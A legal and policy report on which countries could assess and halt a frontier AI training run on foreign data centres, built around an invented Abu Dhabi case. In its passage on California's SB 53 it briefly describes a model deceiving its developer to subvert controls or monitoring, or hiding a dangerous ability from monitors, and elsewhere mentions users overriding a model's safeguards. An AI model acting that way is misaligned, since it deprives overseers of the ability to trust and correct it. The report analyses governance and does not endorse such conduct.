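# Which country can assess and stop an AI training run on foreign computers

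## Background: how a training run comes to involve several countries

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or improves an existing one. In the first stage, a program feeds the model a very large body of text, images or other data in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) to make its predictions slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to favour the behaviour that scored well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, running for weeks or months. Laws tend to measure the scale of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, because operations are much easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure.

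People worry about what a model will be able to do, but developers cannot predict this precisely before training. A company or government may therefore set a capability trigger in advance. This is a level of dangerous ability that calls for a halt or some other action once a model reaches it. A trigger might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or to do most of the work of designing a stronger successor. A trigger determination is the official finding that a model has or has not reached the trigger. A halt order is a binding instruction to stop the training run.

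An order to stop a training run is technically easy to carry out. Whoever operates the computers can end the job, suspend the customer's account or cut the power. Keeping the run stopped is harder, because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Anyone with a recent checkpoint, the training software and enough chips can resume the run elsewhere. A government that controls only the computers can therefore interrupt a run, but ending it also requires power over the people who own the checkpoints.

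### The companies, and an invented case

A large training run usually involves several companies, so its computers and people can easily be in different countries. The developer designs the run and owns the resulting model. The computers often belong to a cloud provider, which operates them and rents out their use. The cloud provider may itself rent space in a building owned by another firm, which supplies electricity, cooling and guards and may not be able to see what its tenants compute. The chips come from a supplier whose government may restrict their export.

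Up to four countries can have some claim on one training run. The home state is where the developer is incorporated or has its headquarters. The host state is where the data centre is. The provider state is where the company operating the computers has its headquarters. A chip-supplier state is one whose export law controls the chips, which in practice is mainly the United States. One country can hold several of these positions.

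This report uses one invented case throughout. A developer in San Francisco wants to train its next model but cannot get enough computing power at home, so it rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati company owns the building, a US cloud provider runs the computers, and the chips are American. The developer's engineers start and control the run remotely from California, while its checkpoints are stored in Abu Dhabi. Six weeks into the run, an engineer sees a test result suggesting that the model may have reached a capability trigger.

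The United States is then the home state, the provider state and the chip-supplier state. The United Arab Emirates is only the host, but every machine doing the work is there. If the run instead takes place in a data centre in Germany, with the same developer, cloud provider and chips, the host is a member of the European Union, so EU law on AI applies there alongside German law.

The case is invented, but the mix of companies in it is plausible. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a similar arrangement. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it, and several US companies would help operate it. The computing would go to US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and to other cloud providers that had approval.

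### Why the computers are abroad

The Abu Dhabi campus has the largest planned capacity of these projects. It is designed for 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, on a site of ten square miles, and the Commerce Department called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Much less has been built so far. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), construction of a first 1-gigawatt phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, were due to come online during 2026. The UAE gets its advanced chips under US export rules, and in return it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother,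 controls G42, so the landlord of a building like this one would be hard to distinguish from the host government.

These accounts contain no good figure for the share of the most advanced computing that is outside the United States. The trade publication MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) put the pipeline of Gulf data-centre projects at $153 billion, but a pipeline consists mostly of plans. A proposed data centre in Finland became a political issue in November 2026, when President Trump singled it out for attack.

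Why would an American developer go abroad at all? Mostly for electricity and permission to build. A large AI data centre can need gigawatts of reliable power, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the obstacles: grid connections that take years in some parts of the country, environmental reviews, and shortages of equipment and skilled labour. Some counties already have moratoriums on new data centres, and bills for statewide ones are advancing. (Brookings also notes that the United States connects new sites to power faster than nearly anyone else, so these are limits on very rapid growth and should not be mistaken for a general inability to build.)

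Public opinion has become another obstacle to building AI data centres in the United States. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by the Arab Gulf States Institute, Jesse Marks cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area. In a separate Annenberg survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% within four months. Marks also describes a supply problem, because imports met 71% of US demand for large power transformers in 2023 and the White House has since restricted foreign grid components. Congress may ease some of these constraints. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026, Associated Press) reports that on 19 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House.

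The Gulf states offer cheap energy and permissive siting rules, and until 2026 they could also offer safety. Their sovereign wealth funds can invest in the infrastructure.

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for US and Israeli air strikes, and its state media said the Bahrain site was hit because it supported US military and intelligence operations. According to Brookings, the attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible next target and included a map.

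The UAE then began to rethink the campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the single site would probably become a network of data centres spread across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground. Two said that officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase would go ahead roughly as planned. In public, G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed". These statements are compatible with what Reuters' sources described, because G42 also said the plan was under "continuous review", and work can progress while the plan is revised.

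The dispersal matters less for the question of authority than one might expect, because all the new sites would still be under the same government. It could matter a good deal to an inspector, because ten guarded halls, some of them inside mountains, are harder to keep track of than one campus that anyone can find on a satellite image.

### Training and serving users

Public discussion of the Abu Dhabi campus has mostly been about inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Distance matters for inference because a request that crosses an ocean takes longer. The Commerce Department presented the campus as a regional platform that could quickly serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Neither Reuters nor Brookings connects the damaged Amazon sites with any training run.

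Training is far less sensitive to distance than inference. No user is waiting for a reply, so a developer can train wherever power is available, including in its own country. Brookings therefore treats where to train as a separate decision from where to run inference, with higher stakes. A training site puts model weights, proprietary software and scarce chips in one place, where a foreign intelligence service might steal them or the host government might use them as leverage.

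Training and inference are different, but a government cannot rule out training at a data centre just because it is described as "for inference". Many of the chips that serve users can also train models. Much of reinforcement learning is itself inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Brookings counts "inference for research" as part of developing frontier models largely for this reason.

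Neither Reuters nor Brookings names a developer that has trained a leading model in the Gulf or in Europe, and neither rules it out. This is weak evidence either way, because a developer can announce a model without saying which buildings it used. The San Francisco developer's run in Abu Dhabi is best read as a hypothetical case that the new buildings and contracts make possible.

### Making rules and enforcing them

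Suppose the US government wants that run stopped. Under international law, whether it may order this is a separate question from whether it may enforce the order in Abu Dhabi, and the answers are very different.

The vocabulary comes most conveniently from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. It has no binding force, though courts and foreign lawyers take it seriously. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, sets out its definitions. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel people to comply. (Between them comes jurisdiction to adjudicate, the authority to apply law through courts and tribunals.)

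The classic source for the difference is a legal dispute over a shipping accident. On the night of 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank, killing eight Turks. The *Lotus* continued to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship unless it could point to a rule of international law allowing it.

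In its *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey by the casting vote of its president. The judges held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty allows it. They rejected France's view that this also stops a state from applying its law, at home, to events abroad, where international law leaves states "a wide measure of discretion". They also held that Turkey could treat the offence as committed on Turkish territory, because its effects were felt on a Turkish ship.

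The day after the collision, Turkish police held an enquiry on board the *Lotus*, which they could do because the ship was by then in a Turkish port. The judges observed that if a Turkish warship at the scene of the collision had sent an officer across to investigate or take evidence, that would "undoubtedly" have broken international law. The ban on acting in foreign territory therefore covers official inspections and questioning as well as arrests and seizures. Inspections and questioning are a large part of what a government would need to do at a data centre before it could make a trigger determination.

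Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the Restatement's chapters on jurisdiction, write in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) that state practice has moved away from *Lotus* on states' freedom to make rules. Under the Restatement, a state now needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it seeks to regulate (section 407), but enforcement remains strictly territorial (section 432).

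A genuine connection usually takes one of a few recognised forms, and the invented case contains several of them.

The territorial principle lets a state regulate people, property and conduct within its borders. This gives the UAE authority over the building, the computers and everyone who works there, whatever their nationality. It also gives the United States authority over the engineers who steer the run from California.

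Under the nationality principle (the Restatement's term is "active personality"), a state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. This is the clearest basis for a US rule about the San Francisco developer's conduct in Abu Dhabi. The principle also covers the cloud provider, which is American too.

The effects principle covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect within the state. Its best-known use is in competition law. Ryngaert recalls that the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers whose agreements in London hurt insurers in the United States, even though Britain already regulated them. The principle is too broad for AI if a dangerous model could do harm anywhere, because nearly every country could then invoke it. It also applies too late, because an unfinished model has not yet had any effects and a halt order is meant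 to prevent them. The older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* also included conduct "intended to have" such an effect, but this helps little against a developer who intends to sell a useful product.

The protective principle concerns threats to the state itself. The Third Restatement described it as reaching conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against the security of the state". Forging a country's currency or spying on it fits this wording. A commercial training run fits it badly, however dangerous the result might be, because the run is not directed against anyone. A government could argue that a severe enough danger ought to count all the same, and might persuade others, but it would be asking them to stretch the principle. (The Restatement also recognises jurisdiction based on the nationality of the victim, and universal jurisdiction over certain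 offences that all states have an interest in suppressing. Neither offers an obvious footing for halting a run before anyone is hurt.)

Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not say how weak a connection can be and still count as genuine. He asks whether a dollar payment that merely clears through an American bank gives the United States a sufficient territorial link. Any claim over the run that rested only on where its chips came from would raise a similar doubt.

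Several states can have a genuine connection with the same run, and international law does not clearly rank them. The Third Restatement treated customary law as requiring a state to refrain from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable, given the interests of other states. The Fourth Restatement concluded that state practice did not support this rule, and kept reasonableness only as a guide for American courts interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert accepts that reading of custom but thinks the Fourth Restatement gave up too much, since a duty to be reasonable can also follow from general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. On either view, these rules do not settle whether the United States or the UAE decides about the run in Abu Dhabi.

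The limit on enforcement is much clearer. Congress could make it a crime for the San Francisco developer to continue the run after a halt order. Prosecutors could then charge its executives in California, and courts could fine the company. To avoid this, the developer's staff could stop the run from their desks, without any US official entering the UAE. But if the developer refused, or had lost control of the run to someone on site, federal agents could not lawfully enter the hall in Abu Dhabi and shut off the computers without Emirati consent. They would need Germany's consent to do the same there, however friendly the two governments were. It is uncertain whether a US agency could lawfully log in from Washington and stop the run itself, because it would be exercising official power over machines in another country even though nobody had travelled there.

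International law may allow the United States to regulate its developer's conduct in Abu Dhabi, but American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise (section 404 of the Restatement). An official therefore can't rely on a statute that doesn't mention foreign data centres.

In November 2026 President Trump threatened a much blunter use of the home state's power over its companies. On the 20th he told reporters, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," but then said that companies could do so if they paid "a tremendous tax" (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said the reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centres. He also said that his administration would not let the Finnish project proceed. He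 gave no details of the tax or of when it might start, and acknowledged that he had not yet told his own officials.

A tax of this kind is jurisdictionally ordinary. The United States would be taxing American companies for what they do abroad and collecting the money at home, without sending anyone to Finland. However, the tax is not tied to capability triggers and does not distinguish between training and serving users. It might not cover the invented case, where an Emirati company puts up the building and the Americans only rent space or computing time; that would depend on wording that does not exist. The tax could also weaken American authority over such runs. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, reports that uncertainty about US policy could give the Gulf's own technology companies an edge. If one of them replaced the US cloud provider in Abu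 Dhabi, the United States would no longer be the provider state, and its authority over the run would depend much more on the developer.

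## The home state: authority over a developer that trains abroad

Even without an American cloud provider in Abu Dhabi, the US government could address a halt order to the developer in San Francisco and leave its engineers to end the run remotely. American courts have issued orders of this kind for a long time. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), a Texan was selling watches in Mexico City under the Bulova name, and the company sued him in Texas. The Supreme Court held that a federal court may order a person properly before it to stop doing something in another country. (In *Abitron v. Hetronic*, in 2023, the Court narrowed how far trademark law reaches abroad. That decision concerned what the statute covers, which is a separate matter from what a judge can tell a defendant to do.)

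A federal injunction binds the company, as well as its officers, agents and employees once they have notice of it. It therefore covers an engineer working remotely from California and a colleague on site in Abu Dhabi, although a US court would struggle to punish the colleague if he stayed there.

The order would have to require the developer's staff to end the job, then lock the checkpoints, cancel the passwords and keys of anyone able to restart the run, and tell the cloud provider to refuse new jobs on the account. The staff should not delete the checkpoints, because whoever makes the trigger determination will want to test them. The order should also forbid the developer to resume the run elsewhere or give the checkpoints to another firm.

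The company obeys because most of what it could lose is at home. A judge can fine it for each day it disobeys and jail executives who refuse to comply. But a developer might treat a fixed penalty of $1 million as a minor cost of a large run.

All this assumes that some law authorises the order. At present, American law mostly requires developers to disclose things.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definitions, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, do not limit where the training happens. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and other later changes. The law covers a developer that intends to use that much computing but has not yet done so, so it applies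 to the San Francisco company in week six of its run.

Covered developers mainly have to produce documents. A large frontier developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

The engineer's test result would probably not count as an incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred already, such as a death after someone stole the weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A result suggesting that the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon does not fit any of these, though it might fit the fourth if the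 model had also hidden the ability from its monitors.

SB 53 gives California no power to halt a run. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. A developer that promised in its framework to stop training at a certain capability could be fined if it continued in Abu Dhabi. This is the closest California comes to a halt rule, but each developer writes its own framework and may later change it.

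An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down fully, including during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a territorial limit. The original scope clause, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The legislature rewrote the act in March 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same limit in the new version.

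The Abu Dhabi run is outside this clause if nobody in New York works on it. A research team in a Manhattan office might bring it inside, since developing the model partly in New York is enough, but it is unclear how large the team's part would have to be. The act will certainly apply once the developer offers the finished model to New Yorkers, but by then the training run will be over.

The act's duties are similar to California's. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It also prohibits some development: under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its required share. A developer that files the statement and pays is no longer barred by this section, whatever its model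 can do.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. No other US state had imposed such a requirement before. Auditors could learn a lot about a foreign run from records the developer keeps in its home country. But a run can begin and end between two annual audits, and the audit requirement does not itself oblige a developer to stop a run.

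These laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan House proposal would let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If a federal law did this without imposing its own reporting duty, the federal government and the states could know less about foreign runs than California can learn now.

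### Federal powers

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed requiring "covered U.S. persons" to report directly to it every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months. The term included US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law along with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The duty would have depended on who was training and at what scale, so the San Francisco developer would have had to report its run in Abu Dhabi. The Bureau also wanted to know about safety testing and who held the model's weights.

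President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had directed the department to collect this information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. Even a final rule would only have produced reports, because the Bureau was relying on a Defense Production Act power to gather information about industry. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

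In June 2026 the Trump administration took two very different measures on frontier models within two weeks. The law firm HSF Kramer describes both. On 2 June, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may show the government an advanced model before its public release. The review lasts up to 30 days and focuses on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The scheme does not require the San Francisco developer to tell the government about a partly trained model in Abu Dhabi.

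On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Mythos 5, the company's most powerful model, was available only to a limited group of organisations. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier, was essentially the same model with added safeguards. The department cited reports that users could override those safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not limit use to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department allowed a set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

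According to HSF Kramer, the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. The episode is good evidence that a home state can get a developer to act at very short notice, with effects in every country where the developer has customers. It is weaker evidence about the law, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and its compliance doesn't show whether the department had the legal power. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, did sue over its loss of access.

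The June directive was about who could use finished models, but the same power might also stop a training run. Export controls apply to transfers, which include sending software abroad and letting a foreign national see controlled technology inside the United States. Computation on its own is not a transfer, but a foreign run depends on several of them. The San Francisco developer has to send Abu Dhabi its training software and, if the run improves an existing model, that model's weights. The Bureau could require a licence for these transfers, and could do so quickly with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company for particular products.

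A control on access by foreign nationals could also interrupt training by accident, because developers employ many foreign engineers. If the June directive had applied to an unfinished model, it would have barred those engineers from working on it.

A licence requirement works best before the run begins. By week six, the software is already in Abu Dhabi, and the machines there have produced the latest checkpoints. The Bureau could forbid the developer to send anything more, which might deprive the run of updates and repairs. To control the checkpoints already on site, it would have to rely on the theory that items made abroad with American technology remain subject to American rules. That theory depends on the chips, so it falls under the powers of the chip-supplier state.

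The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the government control what US persons do anywhere in the world in relation to certain subjects, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This power might cover training a model that has reached a biological-weapons trigger, but the connection is loose. Congress was concerned with Americans who help weapons programmes, and a company training a general model for sale would have a strong argument that it is not helping one.

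### The proposals, applied to Abu Dhabi

In June, around the time of its dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation. The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The San Francisco developer would presumably meet this test wherever it trained, and the obligations for developers do not mention where training takes place.

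The larger gap in the framework is that its remedies concern deployment. A government agency could fine a company for deploying a model with inadequately mitigated risks, forbid it to deploy further models, or restrict access to models already in use, but it could not order the company to end a training run. These remedies may be enough for biological weapons, where the danger is greatest when outsiders can use the model. They are poorly suited to automated AI research, another risk that Anthropic lists, because a developer can use a model to work on its successor without releasing it. The framework's reporting requirements treat internal use as a kind of deployment, but a legislator who followed the framework would need to decide whether the prohibitions also extend to internal use.

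By November, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI with no human in the loop), and pacing the frontier. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the June framework, the plan would cover the training run itself.

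The embedded evaluators would matter most for a run abroad. An outsider with an employee's access in San Francisco could see the engineer's test result as soon as the engineer's colleagues did, without needing anything from the UAE. Anthropic has voluntarily begun hosting such evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

None of the five headings refers to the place of training, which is crucial for a speed limit. If the limit applied only to data centres in the United States, a developer could avoid the wait by renting computers in Abu Dhabi. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has the same difficulty. It defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a set capability level are developed "within a given jurisdiction", which could mean either the United States or the United Arab Emirates if a run in the Emirates is controlled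 from California.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the broadest wording of these proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. The bill would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans to the regulator before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

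The bill would also ban any system that shows even one "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, points out that current models already have traits on the list, by the sponsors' own description. It adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If the engineer's result showed such a trait, the developer could be breaking the law before any official made a trigger determination.

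The ban's reach abroad would depend largely on which acts it prohibits. According to Reason, no person could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a banned system. American courts generally do not treat phrases like "no person" as a clear enough sign that Congress meant a statute to apply abroad. But under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a court also asks where the conduct on which the statute focuses took place. In the invented run, the computation takes place in Abu Dhabi, while the funding and commands come from San Francisco. A prosecutor would therefore rather charge the company with funding the system than with developing it.

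The sponsors want the United States to seek international agreements on development elsewhere. That is the natural approach to a foreign developer, but it does little to address an American developer that trains on foreign computers, because that developer is already subject to American law.

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 comes closest to an explicit power to halt training. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes it as allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Whether such an order could end the run in Abu Dhabi would depend on whether a partly trained model counts as a system and whether Congress states that the power covers American companies' systems abroad. A sentence in the bill's definitions could settle each question.

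### Chinese developers abroad

China faces the same question. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that US rules kept out of China.

China's main rules on generative AI would give the Chinese government little authority over such a run. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that has not led to such a service, so they don't cover an unreleased model even if the developer trains it in China.

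The Chinese government has more options under older, broader laws. The 2021 Data Security Law makes people liable for handling data outside China in ways that harm China's national security or public interest. Training is a way of handling data, so an official could apply this law to a dangerous run in Malaysia. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work "in accordance with law", which could help the government find out what a company is training. China also restricts the export of certain technologies, including some in AI, and a company might need a licence to send them to a foreign data centre. Chinese criminal law covers many offences by Chinese citizens abroad.

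None of these laws has a provision that takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability, and none sets out a procedure for halting a training run. That may matter less than it would in the United States, because a Chinese company with its founders, staff and main market in China has strong reasons to comply with an informal instruction, even if officials can't cite a legal basis for it. But a foreign government would have difficulty confirming that Beijing had given such an instruction or that the company had followed it.

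### When the developer's home is unclear

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer is a single company with one obvious nationality. International law usually decides a company's nationality by formal criteria. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), a case about a company registered in Canada, operating in Spain and owned mostly by Belgians, the International Court of Justice treated the company as Canadian and refused to let Belgium bring a claim for the Belgian shareholders. The case was about which state may seek redress for an injury to a company, but lawyers often apply its test to other questions. The test looks to the place of incorporation and the registered office, both of which a developer can change.

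Suppose the San Francisco company sets up a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi to rent the cluster and employ the staff. The Commerce Department's 2024 definition covered foreign branches, which are legally part of the American company. It did not mention foreign subsidiaries, and one incorporated in the UAE is a separate legal person. The arrangement would not avoid the definition if people in California still ran the job, because the definition also covered anyone located in the United States. It would be more likely to avoid it if the subsidiary hired its own engineers and gave them real control over the job.

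Congress can extend US law to foreign subsidiaries of American companies. US sanctions on Iran, for example, bind foreign companies that Americans own or control, and make the American parent liable for a subsidiary's violations. A court can also order a parent to use its votes and its power to dismiss directors to make a subsidiary comply. Both methods work only if the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions.

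A joint venture weakens that control. If the developer and an Emirati company each owned half, the United States could order the American partner to withdraw its engineers, its software and its consent to use the model. The Emirati partner could continue with whatever was already on the machines. The Iran rules treat a half share as ownership for purposes of liability, so they would apply to the American partner, but a half share would not give it the votes to stop the run. Before the venture began, a careful home state would insist on a veto over training.

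Moving the whole company is slower and may not end the home state's authority. A developer that reincorporated in Abu Dhabi but kept its researchers in California would still be acting on US territory. Governments can also disregard a change of registration. US tax law treats some companies that move their incorporation abroad as American if the old shareholders still own at least 80 per cent, and a law on training could use a similar test. For developers it covers, New York's disclosure rule would require a new statement whenever ownership of a frontier model was transferred, including to a new foreign parent.

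Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed at the end of that year to be bought by Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. By reviewing the export of the technology, the ministry could assert authority over the deal without showing that the company was still Chinese.

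A home state's power over a developer eventually shrinks if the developer moves its people, money and checkpoints abroad as well as its training runs. An American court could do little to a developer that has no staff or assets in the United States and does little business there.

Some laboratories have two plausible home states without having moved. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The home state is therefore the United Kingdom if the test is where the laboratory has its headquarters, and the United States if the test is where its parent is incorporated or based.

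Having two home states can make a run easier to stop, because either could order a halt and the company could obey both orders at once. But the two states have unequal powers. A British order could bind the English company and the staff in London, but Californian colleagues with a copy of the checkpoint might be able to resume the run. An American order to Alphabet would cover the parent company and, because Alphabet controls the group, the London laboratory too. The more likely failure is that, before either government orders a halt, each assumes the other is watching the run. A law could avoid this by requiring every company in the group that helps start or control a run to report it, regardless of which one counts as the developer.

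## The host state: authority over the place where the computers stand

A host state can act on a training run without settling which company is the developer or which country that company belongs to. The computers are on its territory, so it may make and enforce rules for them. In the invented case, Emirati officials could enter the hall in Abu Dhabi, question the staff, copy records, seize disks and order the building's owner to shut the cluster down.

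The host also controls a data centre's access to energy, water and land, which the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) lists among the prerequisites for AI infrastructure. A single training site may need at least 200 acres, and the largest AI sites may draw about 19 million litres of water a day. Singapore used this control between 2019 and 2022, when it paused approvals of new data centres, largely because of the power and land they need. But permits are slow, and they mostly decide whether a company can build at all. To stop a run already under way, officials would more likely tell the operator to end the job, or tell the utility to cut the power. The order to the operator is the better method, because batteries and generators can keep machines going after a power cut, and other customers in the building could lose service.

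The host should cut the outside network connection before it tells anyone about the order. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the developer could copy them to California in under three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A full checkpoint, which also contains the training program's running records, is several times larger but would still take well under an hour to copy. If the only checkpoints are in Abu Dhabi and the network is down, seizing the disks prevents the developer from resuming the run elsewhere.

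These powers can stop machines, but they reveal little about what a model can do. An inspector with an electricity meter can make a fair estimate of a run's scale. Suppose a cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips has drawn 100 megawatts for six weeks. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so there are about 70,000 of them. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for training, the total comes to about 10^26 FLOP, which is the threshold in California's SB 53. (Newer chips would do more with the same power.)

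The reading would be the same whether or not the model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. To find out, someone has to load a checkpoint onto suitable machines and test it, using software that often only the developer has. If the developer has encrypted the checkpoints and keeps the keys in San Francisco, the seized disks are useless for this purpose. A host acting alone can therefore halt a run much more easily than it can determine whether the trigger has been met.

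Territory also gives the host a claim to keep out other governments, including those that act remotely, but states disagree about how far that claim goes. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three groups of states. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory is unlawful. Most Western states accept the narrower rule in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, that such access is unlawful only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is currently a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

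If a US agency logged in from Washington and stopped the Abu Dhabi run, the UAE could argue that the cluster had lost functionality, which would be enough under the narrower rule. If the agency only copied a checkpoint to test it, the machines would keep working, and the UAE would have to rely on the stricter French and African view. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards that view.

### The AI Act and a run in Germany

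If the cluster is instead in Germany, German officials have the same physical means as Emirati ones, but they need a law that permits them to use those means against this run. The obvious candidate is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but left the relevant provisions on its scope unchanged.

The Act's duties depend on where a model goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, reproduces the rule in Article 2. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the Union market, wherever the providers are established. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available there. The rule therefore covers a San Francisco developer that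 trains in Abu Dhabi and sells to Germans, but not one that trains in Germany and sells only to Americans.

In the amended text of the European Union's AI Act, Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(8) as excluding both the first stage of training and later improvement of the model from the Act, as long as nobody has deployed it.

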